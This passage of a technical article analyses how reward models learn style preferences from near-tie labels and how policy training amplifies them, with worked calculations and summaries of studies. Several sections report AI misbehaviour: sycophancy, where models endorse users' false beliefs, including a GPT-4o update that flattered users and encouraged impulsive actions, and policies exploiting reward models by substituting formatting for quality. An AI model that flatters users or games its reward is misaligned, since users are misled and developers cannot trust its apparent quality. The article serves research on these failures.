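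To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but it never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

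These experiments measured values, and there is less evidence on style. Christian and colleagues also compared the language models themselves by calculating which tokens a small Llama model was more likely to produce than a small Gemma model. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the token most skewed towards Llama was "Freedom", while the one most skewed towards Gemma was the Markdown marker for bold text, ahead of "Love". The two language models therefore differed in formatting before any reward training, but the researchers did not report whether the reward models inherited that difference.

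A base model may also favour writing that resembles its own. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

Training reward models from two base models reveals an inherited style preference only if the base models differ in that preference. If both already favour lists, their reward models could agree closely even if the preference came from pretraining. Measuring the style weight at several checkpoints helps distinguish an inherited preference from one learned from near-ties. An inherited preference should be present from the earliest checkpoints and fade if the data do not support it, while one learned from near-ties should grow during training.

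### Distance inside the model

The last explanation concerns the Bradley-Terry loss itself. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that a pair's pull on the reward model's final layer during training has size:

(1 − predicted probability of the winner) × ‖h_winner − h_loser‖

Here h is the internal state that this layer turns into a reward, and the second factor is the distance between the two responses' states. Suppose the model gives the winner a 40% chance in two different pairs, so the first factor is 0.6 for both. If the states are 10 units apart in one pair and 2 in the other, the pulls are 6 and 1.2. The same two factors set an upper limit on the pull for the rest of the network, if the internal states change smoothly with the network's parameters.

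Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that, within each group, updates were larger when the two responses were farther apart. On the RewardBench benchmark, the responses in reasoning pairs were the closest together, and these pairs received the weakest updates. Many of them contain two nearly identical solutions, one of which has a decisive mistake.

If formatting changes the reward model's internal state more than a wrong number does, near-ties between a list and plain prose could influence the model more than clear pairs that share a layout. Xie and colleagues did not test this. A larger change in internal state can only amplify an imbalance already in the labels, because the effects of lists and prose would cancel out if each won half the pairs.

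The NormBT correction gives each pair a weight inversely proportional to its distance. Across two base models and two datasets, it raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3 to 8 percentage points. RM-Bench is more informative about style, because the worse response in its Hard pairs has the more elaborate style. With the standard loss, one reward model scored 84.6% on Easy pairs and 29.5% on Hard pairs. With NormBT, the scores were 83.8% and 32.5%. The gap shrank only from 55 points to 51, so distance seems to account for little of that model's preference for elaborate style. However, this comparison involves only one pair of models.

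Dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its responses could even strengthen a style preference. In the worked example, the responses in a near-tie differ by one step of style, while those in a clear pair differ by one step of style and one of substance, so they are √2 apart. The division therefore gives near-ties more influence and raises the style weight from 0.84 to about 0.90.

### Retraining with and without near-ties

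The most direct way to test for tie-breaking is to change the near-ties and retrain. The auditor trains four versions of the reward model from the same base:

- one on the original data, with near-ties kept
- one with the near-ties removed
- one with the near-ties kept but their winners assigned at random
- one with an equal number of pairs removed at random

Removing near-ties also shrinks the dataset, by 70% in the worked example, so random removal is needed as a comparison. A smaller dataset can change a reward model in many ways, such as by leaving more of the base model's habits in place. The version with random winners is the same size as the original.

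The auditor then measures each version's style weight on the same counterfactual pairs. The table gives the results for the worked example and three variations.

| Cause of the style weight | Near-ties kept | Near-ties removed | Random winners | Random pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaking habit | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Tie-breaking habit and leakage | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Leakage alone | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
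| People value style in every pair | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 1.10 |

In the two rows with leakage, the right answer is the more styled one in 80% of clear pairs. The model correctly identifies the right answer in 90% of clear pairs and labels the wrong one as right in the other 10%. Without these errors, removing the near-ties would reduce the style weight to zero.

Leakage therefore produces a style weight that remains after near-ties are removed. When leakage is the only cause, removing them raises the weight from 0.09 to 0.41. The near-ties, whose winners were picked by coin toss, had provided evidence that style does not predict the winner. Without them, the model trains only on pairs in which style and correctness go together.

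Choosing the winners of near-ties at random lowers the style weight from 1.10 to 0.23 even when people value style in every pair. The randomized pairs counteract a style preference whatever its source, as Moya and colleagues found in their analysis of tie training. A drop after randomization is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that near-ties caused the preference.

A preference learned from a strong model's formatting habits would behave like leakage, because the clear pairs that model wins would still reward its style. An inherited preference should appear in all four versions and be strongest in the two trained on less data. The effect of representation distance is harder to isolate this way. If it amplifies a tie-breaking habit, removing the near-ties also removes the amplified part, so the auditor would have to repeat the experiment with a correction such as NormBT.

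Errors in sorting the pairs can make the effect of tie-breaking look like it has another cause. If the auditor misses a tenth of the near-ties in the worked example, the version meant to exclude near-ties still has a style weight of 0.27. If the auditor misses a fifth, the weight is 0.43, about half the original. Real reward models may be more sensitive than the example. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% of biased data to a debiased preference dataset could give reward models a substantial format bias.

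Disagreement between annotators is a poor way to choose which pairs to remove, and expert ratings of correctness are safer. Zhang and colleagues found that much of this disagreement reflects personal taste, so some contested pairs may contain real differences that people valued differently.

### Evidence from human data

Nobody appears to have published this four-way comparison on natural human preferences. Moya and colleagues tested random-winner ties only on data they had constructed. In the closest experiment on human choices, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on WebGPT, then trained a new one on roughly the half of the pairs where the first model had the lowest confidence. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and from 0.55 to 0.31 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as labels.

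If the uncertain pairs were mostly near-ties, this experiment selected near-ties instead of removing them, so a tie-breaking habit should have strengthened the length preference, as it would in the worked example. But a reward model that relies on length will be least sure about pairs of similar length, so selecting uncertain pairs removes much of the information about length, whatever the annotators did. The correlation also differs from a style weight, because longer responses may contain more substance.

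Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length preference may instead come from reward models relying too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response wins. The first model's reward gaps stayed near zero for most pairs, and its confident predictions, both right and wrong, usually favoured the longer response. Some of the easy pairs could still be near-ties in substance, since the model may find a pair easy only because the responses clearly differ in length.

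The near-tie explanation therefore rests on derivations, experiments with constructed data and evidence that people's choices lean towards certain styles. These make it a credible cause, but they do not show how much of any deployed reward model's style preference comes from near-ties. A developer who already has the original model can estimate that share without running all four versions. With the proportions in the worked example, the version without near-ties and its random-removal control would together need 60% as many training pairs as the original run.

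## How far policy training amplifies a style preference

A style weight that looks small in a reward model can change almost every response of the chatbot trained on it. The size of the effect depends on the KL coefficient, how often the starting model already uses the style, and whether that model's responses to a prompt differ in anything besides style.

### The KL-regularized optimum

For the KL-penalized objective described earlier, the best possible policy gives each response the probability

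π(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. The formula is exact if the policy can take any form. Algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) only approximate it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out.

Suppose the possible responses to a prompt are equally good, and some have a numbered list while the rest don't. Dividing the probability of a list by the probability of plain prose removes Z:

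new odds of a list = old odds × exp(style weight / β)

In the table, the reference policy uses lists in 20% of its responses, or odds of 1 to 4. One column uses the style weight of 0.84 from the easier case of the worked example, and the other uses a much smaller weight.

| KL coefficient β | Lists, style weight 0.84 | Lists, style weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 26% |
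| 0.1 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 88% |

If the coefficient is 1 and the reference policy uses lists half the time, the best policy would use them in 70% of responses, which is also how often the reward model predicts annotators would choose the list. With a smaller coefficient, the best policy would use lists more often than annotators would choose them. Developers often use smaller coefficients. *From Lists to Emojis* used 0.1 for DPO and started PPO at 0.01. However, real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

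The same formula applies to substance. In the easier case, a right answer raises the reward by 1.60, so at a coefficient of 1 the odds of a right answer rise about fivefold, and a policy that was right half the time becomes right 83% of the time. Optimization strengthens any feature that the reward model favours, whether style or substance, as long as the policy's responses differ in it.

That condition matters more for substance than for style. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a policy does something is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference policy already does it on that prompt. If the reference policy always or never answers a question correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so rewarding correctness can't change how often the trained policy gets it right.

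Suppose the reference policy always answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly, always answers 20 wrongly, and answers the other 20 correctly half the time. It uses lists in 20% of its responses to every prompt. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy rises from 70% to just under its maximum of 80%, while the share of responses with lists rises from 20% to 99.9% on every prompt.

### Near-ties among a policy's own samples

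Annotators sometimes compare responses from different models, but policy training nearly always compares the current policy's responses with one another to find which score best. Eight samples about the runny yolk will probably all recommend six minutes, so the substance weight, however large, adds the same amount to all eight rewards, and training reinforces the samples whose style scores highest.

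Groups like this become more common as models improve. If a policy answers correctly 70% of the time, all eight samples are right or all eight are wrong in only 6% of groups. At 95% accuracy the share is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. Like the earlier figures for pairs, these assume independent samples and consider only correctness.

An automatic checker for mathematical answers would give all eight correct responses the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from them. A reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. When the responses are all correct, a style weight can determine the small differences between their scores because there is no difference in correctness to outweigh it.

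### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. If the responses are equally good and differ only in whether they have a list, any positive style weight makes a list win whenever at least one is available. With lists in 20% of samples, the chance is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Samples per prompt | Chance that the selected response has a list |
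|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

Selection uses only the ranking, so the size of the style weight doesn't affect this calculation. A weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.84.

Real rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to this style preference, which weakens its effect. Suppose each response's reward includes a random component with a standard deviation of 0.64, so that the gap between two responses has a standard deviation of about 0.9. The highest-scoring of 16 samples is then a list about 67% of the time with a style weight of 0.84, but only about 25% of the time with a weight of 0.10. A small style weight therefore strongly affects best-of-n selection only when the samples' rewards differ little for other reasons.

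If the samples differ in substance, the result depends on whether the reward model gives more weight to substance or to style. Suppose half the samples are right and a fifth have lists, independently of each other. In the easier case, being right outweighs one step of style, so the best of 16 is almost always right. In the harder case, the weights are 0.46 for substance and 0.74 for style, so the reward model ranks any list, even a wrong one, above every right plain answer. The best of 16 is then right only 84% of the time, because the samples often include a wrong list but no right one.

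Developers also use this kind of selection to make new training pairs. In a common recipe for DPO, they sample several responses to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and label the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. If five samples are equally good and each has a 20% chance of being a list, about 67% of prompts produce a pair in which a list beats plain prose, and none produces the reverse. The reward model therefore picks the list in every such pair, although the human annotators it learned from chose the list in only 75% of near-ties.

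### Group normalization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards puts all prompts on the same scale, which also enlarges a small style gap.

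Suppose two of eight equally good responses have lists, and a list adds v to the reward. The group mean is then v/4 above the reward of a plain response. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation of a yes-or-no property that k of N responses have as √((k/N)(1 − k/N)), which is 0.433 here, so the standard deviation of the reward is 0.433v. The advantage of a response with a list is therefore 0.75v / 0.433v = 1.73, and that of a plain response is −0.58. Because v cancels, these advantages don't depend on how much reward a list adds. A rarer style has a larger advantage, and a single list among eight would have an advantage of 2.65.

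*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, and that every group in which the rewards differ at all receives the same total of squared advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward gap. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the gaps are about as small as the constant.

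Normalization also gives groups of near-ties more influence on style than groups whose responses differ in quality. Suppose four of the eight responses are right, including one of the two lists. With the easier case's weights, the standard deviation is 0.88, and the difference in advantage is 1.82 between right and wrong answers and 0.96 between lists and plain responses. When all eight responses are equally good, the difference between lists and plain responses rises to 2.31, about 2.4 times as large.

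The random component of the reward limits this effect, as it does in best-of-n selection. When its standard deviation is again 0.64, the difference between lists and plain responses in a group of equally good answers falls from 2.31 to 1.15 for a style weight of 0.84, and to 0.16 for a weight of 0.10.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges random variation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it makes updates disproportionately noisy on prompts where rewards vary little. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the division out of its method because it amplifies noise in continuous rewards. But noise tends to average out over many prompts, as annotators' random errors do, while a style preference accumulates.

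*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Small gaps in reward therefore stay small. A list in the group of eight has an advantage of 0.63 if the style weight is 0.84, but less than 0.01 if the weight is 0.01. Another variant, DAPO, drops groups in which every reward is the same. This removes uninformative groups when a checker marks answers right or wrong, but a reward model's scores would rarely be identical, so groups of near-ties would stay.

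Normalization, which divides by the group's standard deviation, can also change where training ends. If groups are very large and responses differ only in style, the end point is the same for any positive style weight. With a KL coefficient of 1, lists would rise from 20% to about 68%, compared with 37% without the division when the style weight is 0.84. With a coefficient of 0.3, the KL penalty would no longer keep lists below 100%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* reports a related shift for a reward that favours diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction at two group sizes.

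### When optimization makes a style rarer

Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, across the reference policy's responses, it is positively correlated with exp(reward / β), where β is the KL coefficient. (Their paper uses β for the inverse, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.) A positive average style weight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for amplification. When optimization is weak, the condition is that responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than those without it, but as optimization gets stronger, the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses.

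An invented example shows why an auditor should look at more than the average. Plain responses all have a reward of 0. Nine in ten lists have a reward of 0.41, which means annotators prefer them to plain prose 60% of the time. The rest are badly broken and lose 99% of their comparisons, for a reward of about −4.6. Lists win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is −0.09. Very weak optimization would make lists slightly rarer. But their share rises from 20% to 25% at a coefficient of 1, to 47% at 0.3, and to 93% at 0.1, because training makes the good lists more common and the broken ones rarer.

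Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule. The relevant correlation is between the style and a response's reward percentile raised to the power n − 1, so as n grows, only responses near the top of the ranking affect the result.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward gap back to the labels. The gap can come only from pairs in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of their choices on those pairs. If the choices don't fit the model, as in the worked example, this holds only when the average log-odds are large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

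Researchers studying sycophancy, which they defined as endorsing a user's false belief, added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. They then had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n responses from an ordinary instruction-following model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction.

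The experiment supports the theory of amplification, including its prediction that optimization sometimes helps. However, it is not evidence about near-ties, because a response that endorses a false belief is clearly worse in substance than one that corrects it. The reward models sometimes got these clear pairs wrong.

### From a few hundred pairs to a trained policy

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) traces a format preference from training labels to a policy. The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point. For their baseline, they deleted every sample that contained bold type or lists. To add a preference for lists, they took responses with lists, made copies without them, and labelled each original as the winner. They did the same for bold.

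The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted version higher. There were 200 test pairs for each format, and the two versions in a pair differed only in that format.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Lists preferred, after adding list pairs | Bold preferred, after adding bold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
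| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The added pairs are artificial near-ties with a tie-breaking rate of 1, and 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. They are direct evidence that consistently broken near-ties can teach a reward model to prefer a style.

A small percentage of added pairs was enough because, after the deletions, they were the only pairs in which list formatting differed, so no other pairs counteracted them. If 30% of the other pairs had differed in list formatting and lists had won half of those, then by the straight-line formula given earlier, adding 0.7% of one-sided pairs would produce a style weight of only about 0.05. Real datasets contain many pairs in which only one response has a list, so a few hundred bad labels would usually do much less damage than they did here.

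The baseline model's preference for bold is harder to explain, because its training data contained no bold. It scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance. If the preference is real, annotators' habits in this dataset cannot have caused it, and the most likely source is the Llama 3 model that the reward model started from.

#### Effects on the policy

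The researchers tested best-of-n selection on Llama-3-8B-it, which already formatted its responses often. When the reward model had both added preferences, the share of responses with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are far smaller than the simple calculation predicts. If every prompt had a 57% chance of a list and nothing else affected the reward, choosing the better of two samples would have given lists 82% of the time. Other differences between the samples must have influenced the reward, or else the model nearly always used a list on some prompts and never on others, so selection rarely had a choice between a response with a list and one without.

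Llama-3-8B-it was also trained with DPO, using its own responses labelled by each of four reward models. All four resulting policies used more bold and more lists than the model did before DPO, including the one trained with the baseline reward model.

The online methods, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score, began with a model that used little bold text. The table compares this starting model with the paper's policies and with two that other groups trained from the same model without deliberately adding format pairs.

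| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| Other group's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1 | 64.0 |
| Other group's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1 | 67.7 |

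Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by 3.4, but scores for maths and code hardly changed. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses to general requests, more than tripled. That benchmark adjusts for length but not for formatting, and in the same study GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. Some of the apparent gain in quality therefore probably comes from formatting, though no test separated the effect of formatting from real improvement.

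The policies from other groups suggest that ordinary preference data can produce as much formatting as deliberately biased data. Their reward models were trained on larger datasets, which included UltraFeedback, and one of them led to more bold text than any of the deliberately biased runs. This comparison can't separate the effect of near-ties from other causes of a format preference.

*From Lists to Emojis* attributes the stronger effect of online training to continued exploration, in which the policy keeps finding new ways to exploit the reward model. The KL penalty could also explain it. The researchers replaced the reference policy with the current one after each of three rounds of iterative DPO, so the penalty measured only the change since the previous round. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of a response in the preferred style by exp(style weight / β), so three rounds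 at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. The first round alone produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on three times as many prompts, which is consistent with this explanation.

These policies had 8 billion parameters, and reward models have changed since. Bharadwaj and colleagues still found a strong preference for structured answers in 2025, but Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that some newer reward models penalize length. Training a policy on one of those models would amplify brevity by the same mechanism.

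### Style features inside a trained model

Counting lists in a policy's output shows whether formatting increased, but not how much of the training objective the policy met by adding formatting. To find out, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal features in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They froze two instruction-following Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer of each. They then trained a small adapter that could only turn the autoencoder's features up or down, using UltraFeedback data and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy.

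A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concerned things like Markdown, lists and punctuation, and alignment features concerned ethics, safety and honesty. In the 2B model, the adapter raised the share of active features that were style features by 155% and lowered the share that were alignment features by 44%. In the 9B model, it raised the style share by 256% and lowered the alignment share by 54%.

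The researchers then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the adapter's improvement in the 2B model and 21% in the 9B model. Cancelling the alignment changes undid 1% and 6%, respectively. The effects of the two categories aren't additive, especially in the 9B model, so these percentages aren't each category's exact share of the improvement.

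The results of Ferrao and colleagues support the claim that style features did more to lower the loss than features about ethics and honesty. They conclude more broadly that the adapter used presentation as a proxy for quality, but most of what makes an answer good, such as giving the right time to boil an egg, falls into neither category. The 9B model also achieved most of its improvement without the style changes.

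The adapters also damaged the models. The 9B model's score on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Training a new adapter that couldn't adjust the style features raised these scores only to 19% and 5.6%. A publicly released version of the 9B model, trained with SimPO in the usual way, kept its maths ability, so the collapse comes from the adapter method. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extremes. The study used a version of UltraFeedback labelled by a reward model and did not separate near-ties from clear pairs, so it shows how preference optimization can amplify a style signal but does not identify the signal's source.

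### The labelling loop

Policy training also changes the data for the next reward model. Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest policy, and a policy that has trained on a reward model tends to give more similar answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real users. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, the average number of meaningfully different answers it gave to each prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a 70B model, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.31. Even before this training, the 70B model had given the same one-word answer all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet.

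When answers become more similar, annotators have more near-ties to break. In the easier case, if near-ties rise from 70% to 90% of the pairs and nothing else changes, the style weight rises from 0.84 to about 1.02, and the next policy trains against that higher weight. The remaining clear pairs may also contain subtler mistakes, which would move the data towards the harder case and reduce the reward for being right.

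Annotators can speed up the narrowing if they break ties in favour of familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to prefer responses to which a base model gave higher probability, even among responses matched on correctness. If this preference adds 0.1 times the log of a response's reference probability to its reward, the best policy at a KL coefficient of 0.1 squares the reference probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Two equally good answers with reference probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 69% and 31%.

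For any single style, the loop eventually runs out of response pairs that differ in that style. If 20% of a policy's responses have lists, two independent samples differ in whether they have one 32% of the time. At 50% they differ half the time, and at 99.9% almost never, so annotators rarely choose between a list and plain prose. The preference can then shift to features that still vary, such as the number of headings or the tone of the opening line. A developer who trains only on fresh comparisons would also stop learning whether annotators still like lists.

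Separate evidence supports the steps of this loop, but none of the studies described here followed a tie-breaking habit through several rounds of human labelling and policy training. Developers can interrupt the loop, for example by sampling from several models or by penalizing a style during training.

### Two cases from OpenAI

Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace a deployed chatbot's style to its source. OpenAI has published some of this information for two unwanted habits.

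OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

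A small change in the mix of rewards can make training amplify a behaviour it would otherwise suppress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward lowers a flattering response's score by 0.2 and users' ratings raise it by 0.6. With the main reward alone and a KL coefficient of 0.1, flattery would fall from 20% of responses to 3%. With 70% of the weight on the main reward and 30% on the ratings, the net reward for flattery would be +0.04, and flattery would rise from 20% to 27%.

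OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't mention near-ties in its account, and a thumbs-up rates a single response, so users didn't have to choose between two equally good ones. Encouraging an impulsive decision is also a fault of substance as well as tone.

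The other habit was purely one of style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The word was most common among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

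To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training task with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, where OpenAI found many examples containing the words. GPT-5.5 started training before the company identified the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

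In this case, rewarding a small verbal habit made it spread through policy training and reused outputs, much as the calculations would predict. Many of the compared outputs may have been near-ties in substance, since a goblin metaphor seldom changes whether an answer is right. But OpenAI doesn't report how good the outputs were otherwise, or whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, so the case doesn't show that annotators' tie-breaking taught the model to favor goblins.

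## Changing how near-ties are labelled and used

Developers can change what the reward model learns from near-ties to weaken its style preference before policy training amplifies it. They can drop these pairs, let annotators call a tie, give weak preferences less influence, or pick the winners at random. The table applies each option to the easier case of the worked example, in which 70% of pairs are near-ties, the more styled response wins 75% of those, and the right answer wins 80% of the clear pairs. The last column is the substance weight divided by the style weight, which is the number of steps of style that would cancel out a right answer.

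| Treatment of the pairs | Substance weight | Style weight | Steps of style worth a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners used as recorded | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Near-ties dropped | 1.39 | 0 | – |
| Tie option, declared ties dropped | 1.51 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Tie option, declared ties kept as ties | 1.93 | 0.41 | 4.7 |
| Tie option, declared ties given random winners | 1.23 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| Clear pairs given three times the weight | 1.48 | 0.57 | 2.6 |
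| Clear pairs given a margin of 1 | 2.34 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| All near-ties given random winners | 1.39 | 0 | – |

None of these options makes annotators better at spotting mistakes. In the harder case, where the right answer wins only 60% of clear pairs, dropping the near-ties or randomizing their winners still brings the style weight to zero, but the substance weight is only 0.41.

### Dropping near-ties

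Dropping near-ties loses no information about substance, because the answers in these pairs don't differ in substance. In the worked example, dropping them leaves 30% of the pairs to train on. The right answer is the plainer one in half of those, so the reward model learns a style weight of zero.

Clear pairs in real data are rarely this balanced, so correlation leakage can remain. In the earlier retraining comparison, where both causes were present, dropping the near-ties left a style weight of 0.41, while assigning their winners at random left only 0.09.

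### Letting annotators call a tie

A tie option does little unless training uses the ties. Suppose annotators declare a tie in 60% of near-ties and 10% of clear pairs, and otherwise choose at the same rates as before. If the developer discards the declared ties, near-ties still make up about half of the remaining pairs, and the more styled response still wins 75% of them. The style weight falls only from 0.84 to 0.65.

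The alternative is to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that has three outcomes. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* proposes a version that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × e^(r_A + r_B) / [(e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B)) × (θe^(r_A) + e^(r_B))]

The parameter θ is at least 1 and sets how readily people call a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When θ is 3 and the two rewards are equal, each response wins a quarter of the time and half the comparisons are ties.

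For any θ above 1, a tie is most likely when the reward gap is zero. Training on a declared tie between a list and plain prose therefore pulls their rewards together. Fitting this model to the worked example gives θ ≈ 3.2, a substance weight of 1.93 and a style weight of 0.41. These rewards aren't on quite the same scale as Bradley-Terry rewards, so it is fairer to compare the ratio between the weights. It now takes nearly five steps of style to cancel out a right answer, up from about two.

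The fit isn't perfect, because a single θ has to cover both clear pairs and near-ties. The fitted model predicts ties in about 28% of clear pairs, but annotators called ties in only 10%. When annotators miss an error and call a tie, the model also learns that a right and a wrong answer are equally good. Some of the preference for lists remains, because an annotator who likes lists strongly enough never calls a tie.

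*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* also covers the case where annotators who see a tie must still choose. If they choose at random, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model underestimates every reward gap. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 0.77, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. The paper proposes a correction that undoes this shrinkage for existing datasets without tie labels.

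The correction assumes that annotators break ties at random. If they consistently favor lists instead, it enlarges the gap due to style along with all the others. With θ = 3, a style gap of 0.84 would become about 1.09. The paper's tests don't establish how the method handles this habit, because language models supplied the tie labels.

### Using the strength of a preference

Many datasets record whether a response was slightly or much better, and there are two common ways to use this rating, *m*, in the loss:

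scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

margin loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

The scaled loss gives a pair rated 3 three times the weight of a pair rated 1. The margin loss trains the model to produce a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared both with the ordinary loss on the same data, and the scaled loss produced the most accurate reward models on the RewardBench benchmark. The comparison measured overall accuracy, not style weights, and the researchers had already removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

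In the worked example, suppose annotators rate every near-tie 1 and every clear pair 3. Scaling the loss by these ratings reduces the near-ties' share of the total weight from 70% to 44% and the style weight from 0.84 to 0.57. Using a margin of 1 for clear pairs and none for near-ties barely changes the style weight, but raises the substance weight from 1.60 to 2.34. Both methods increase the value of a right answer to between 2.5 and 3 style steps.

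The smallest margin should be zero. If the weakest preferences have a margin of 1, the loss trains the model to widen the reward gap between responses that annotators could hardly tell apart. Near-ties alone would then give a style weight of 1.78 instead of 1.10.

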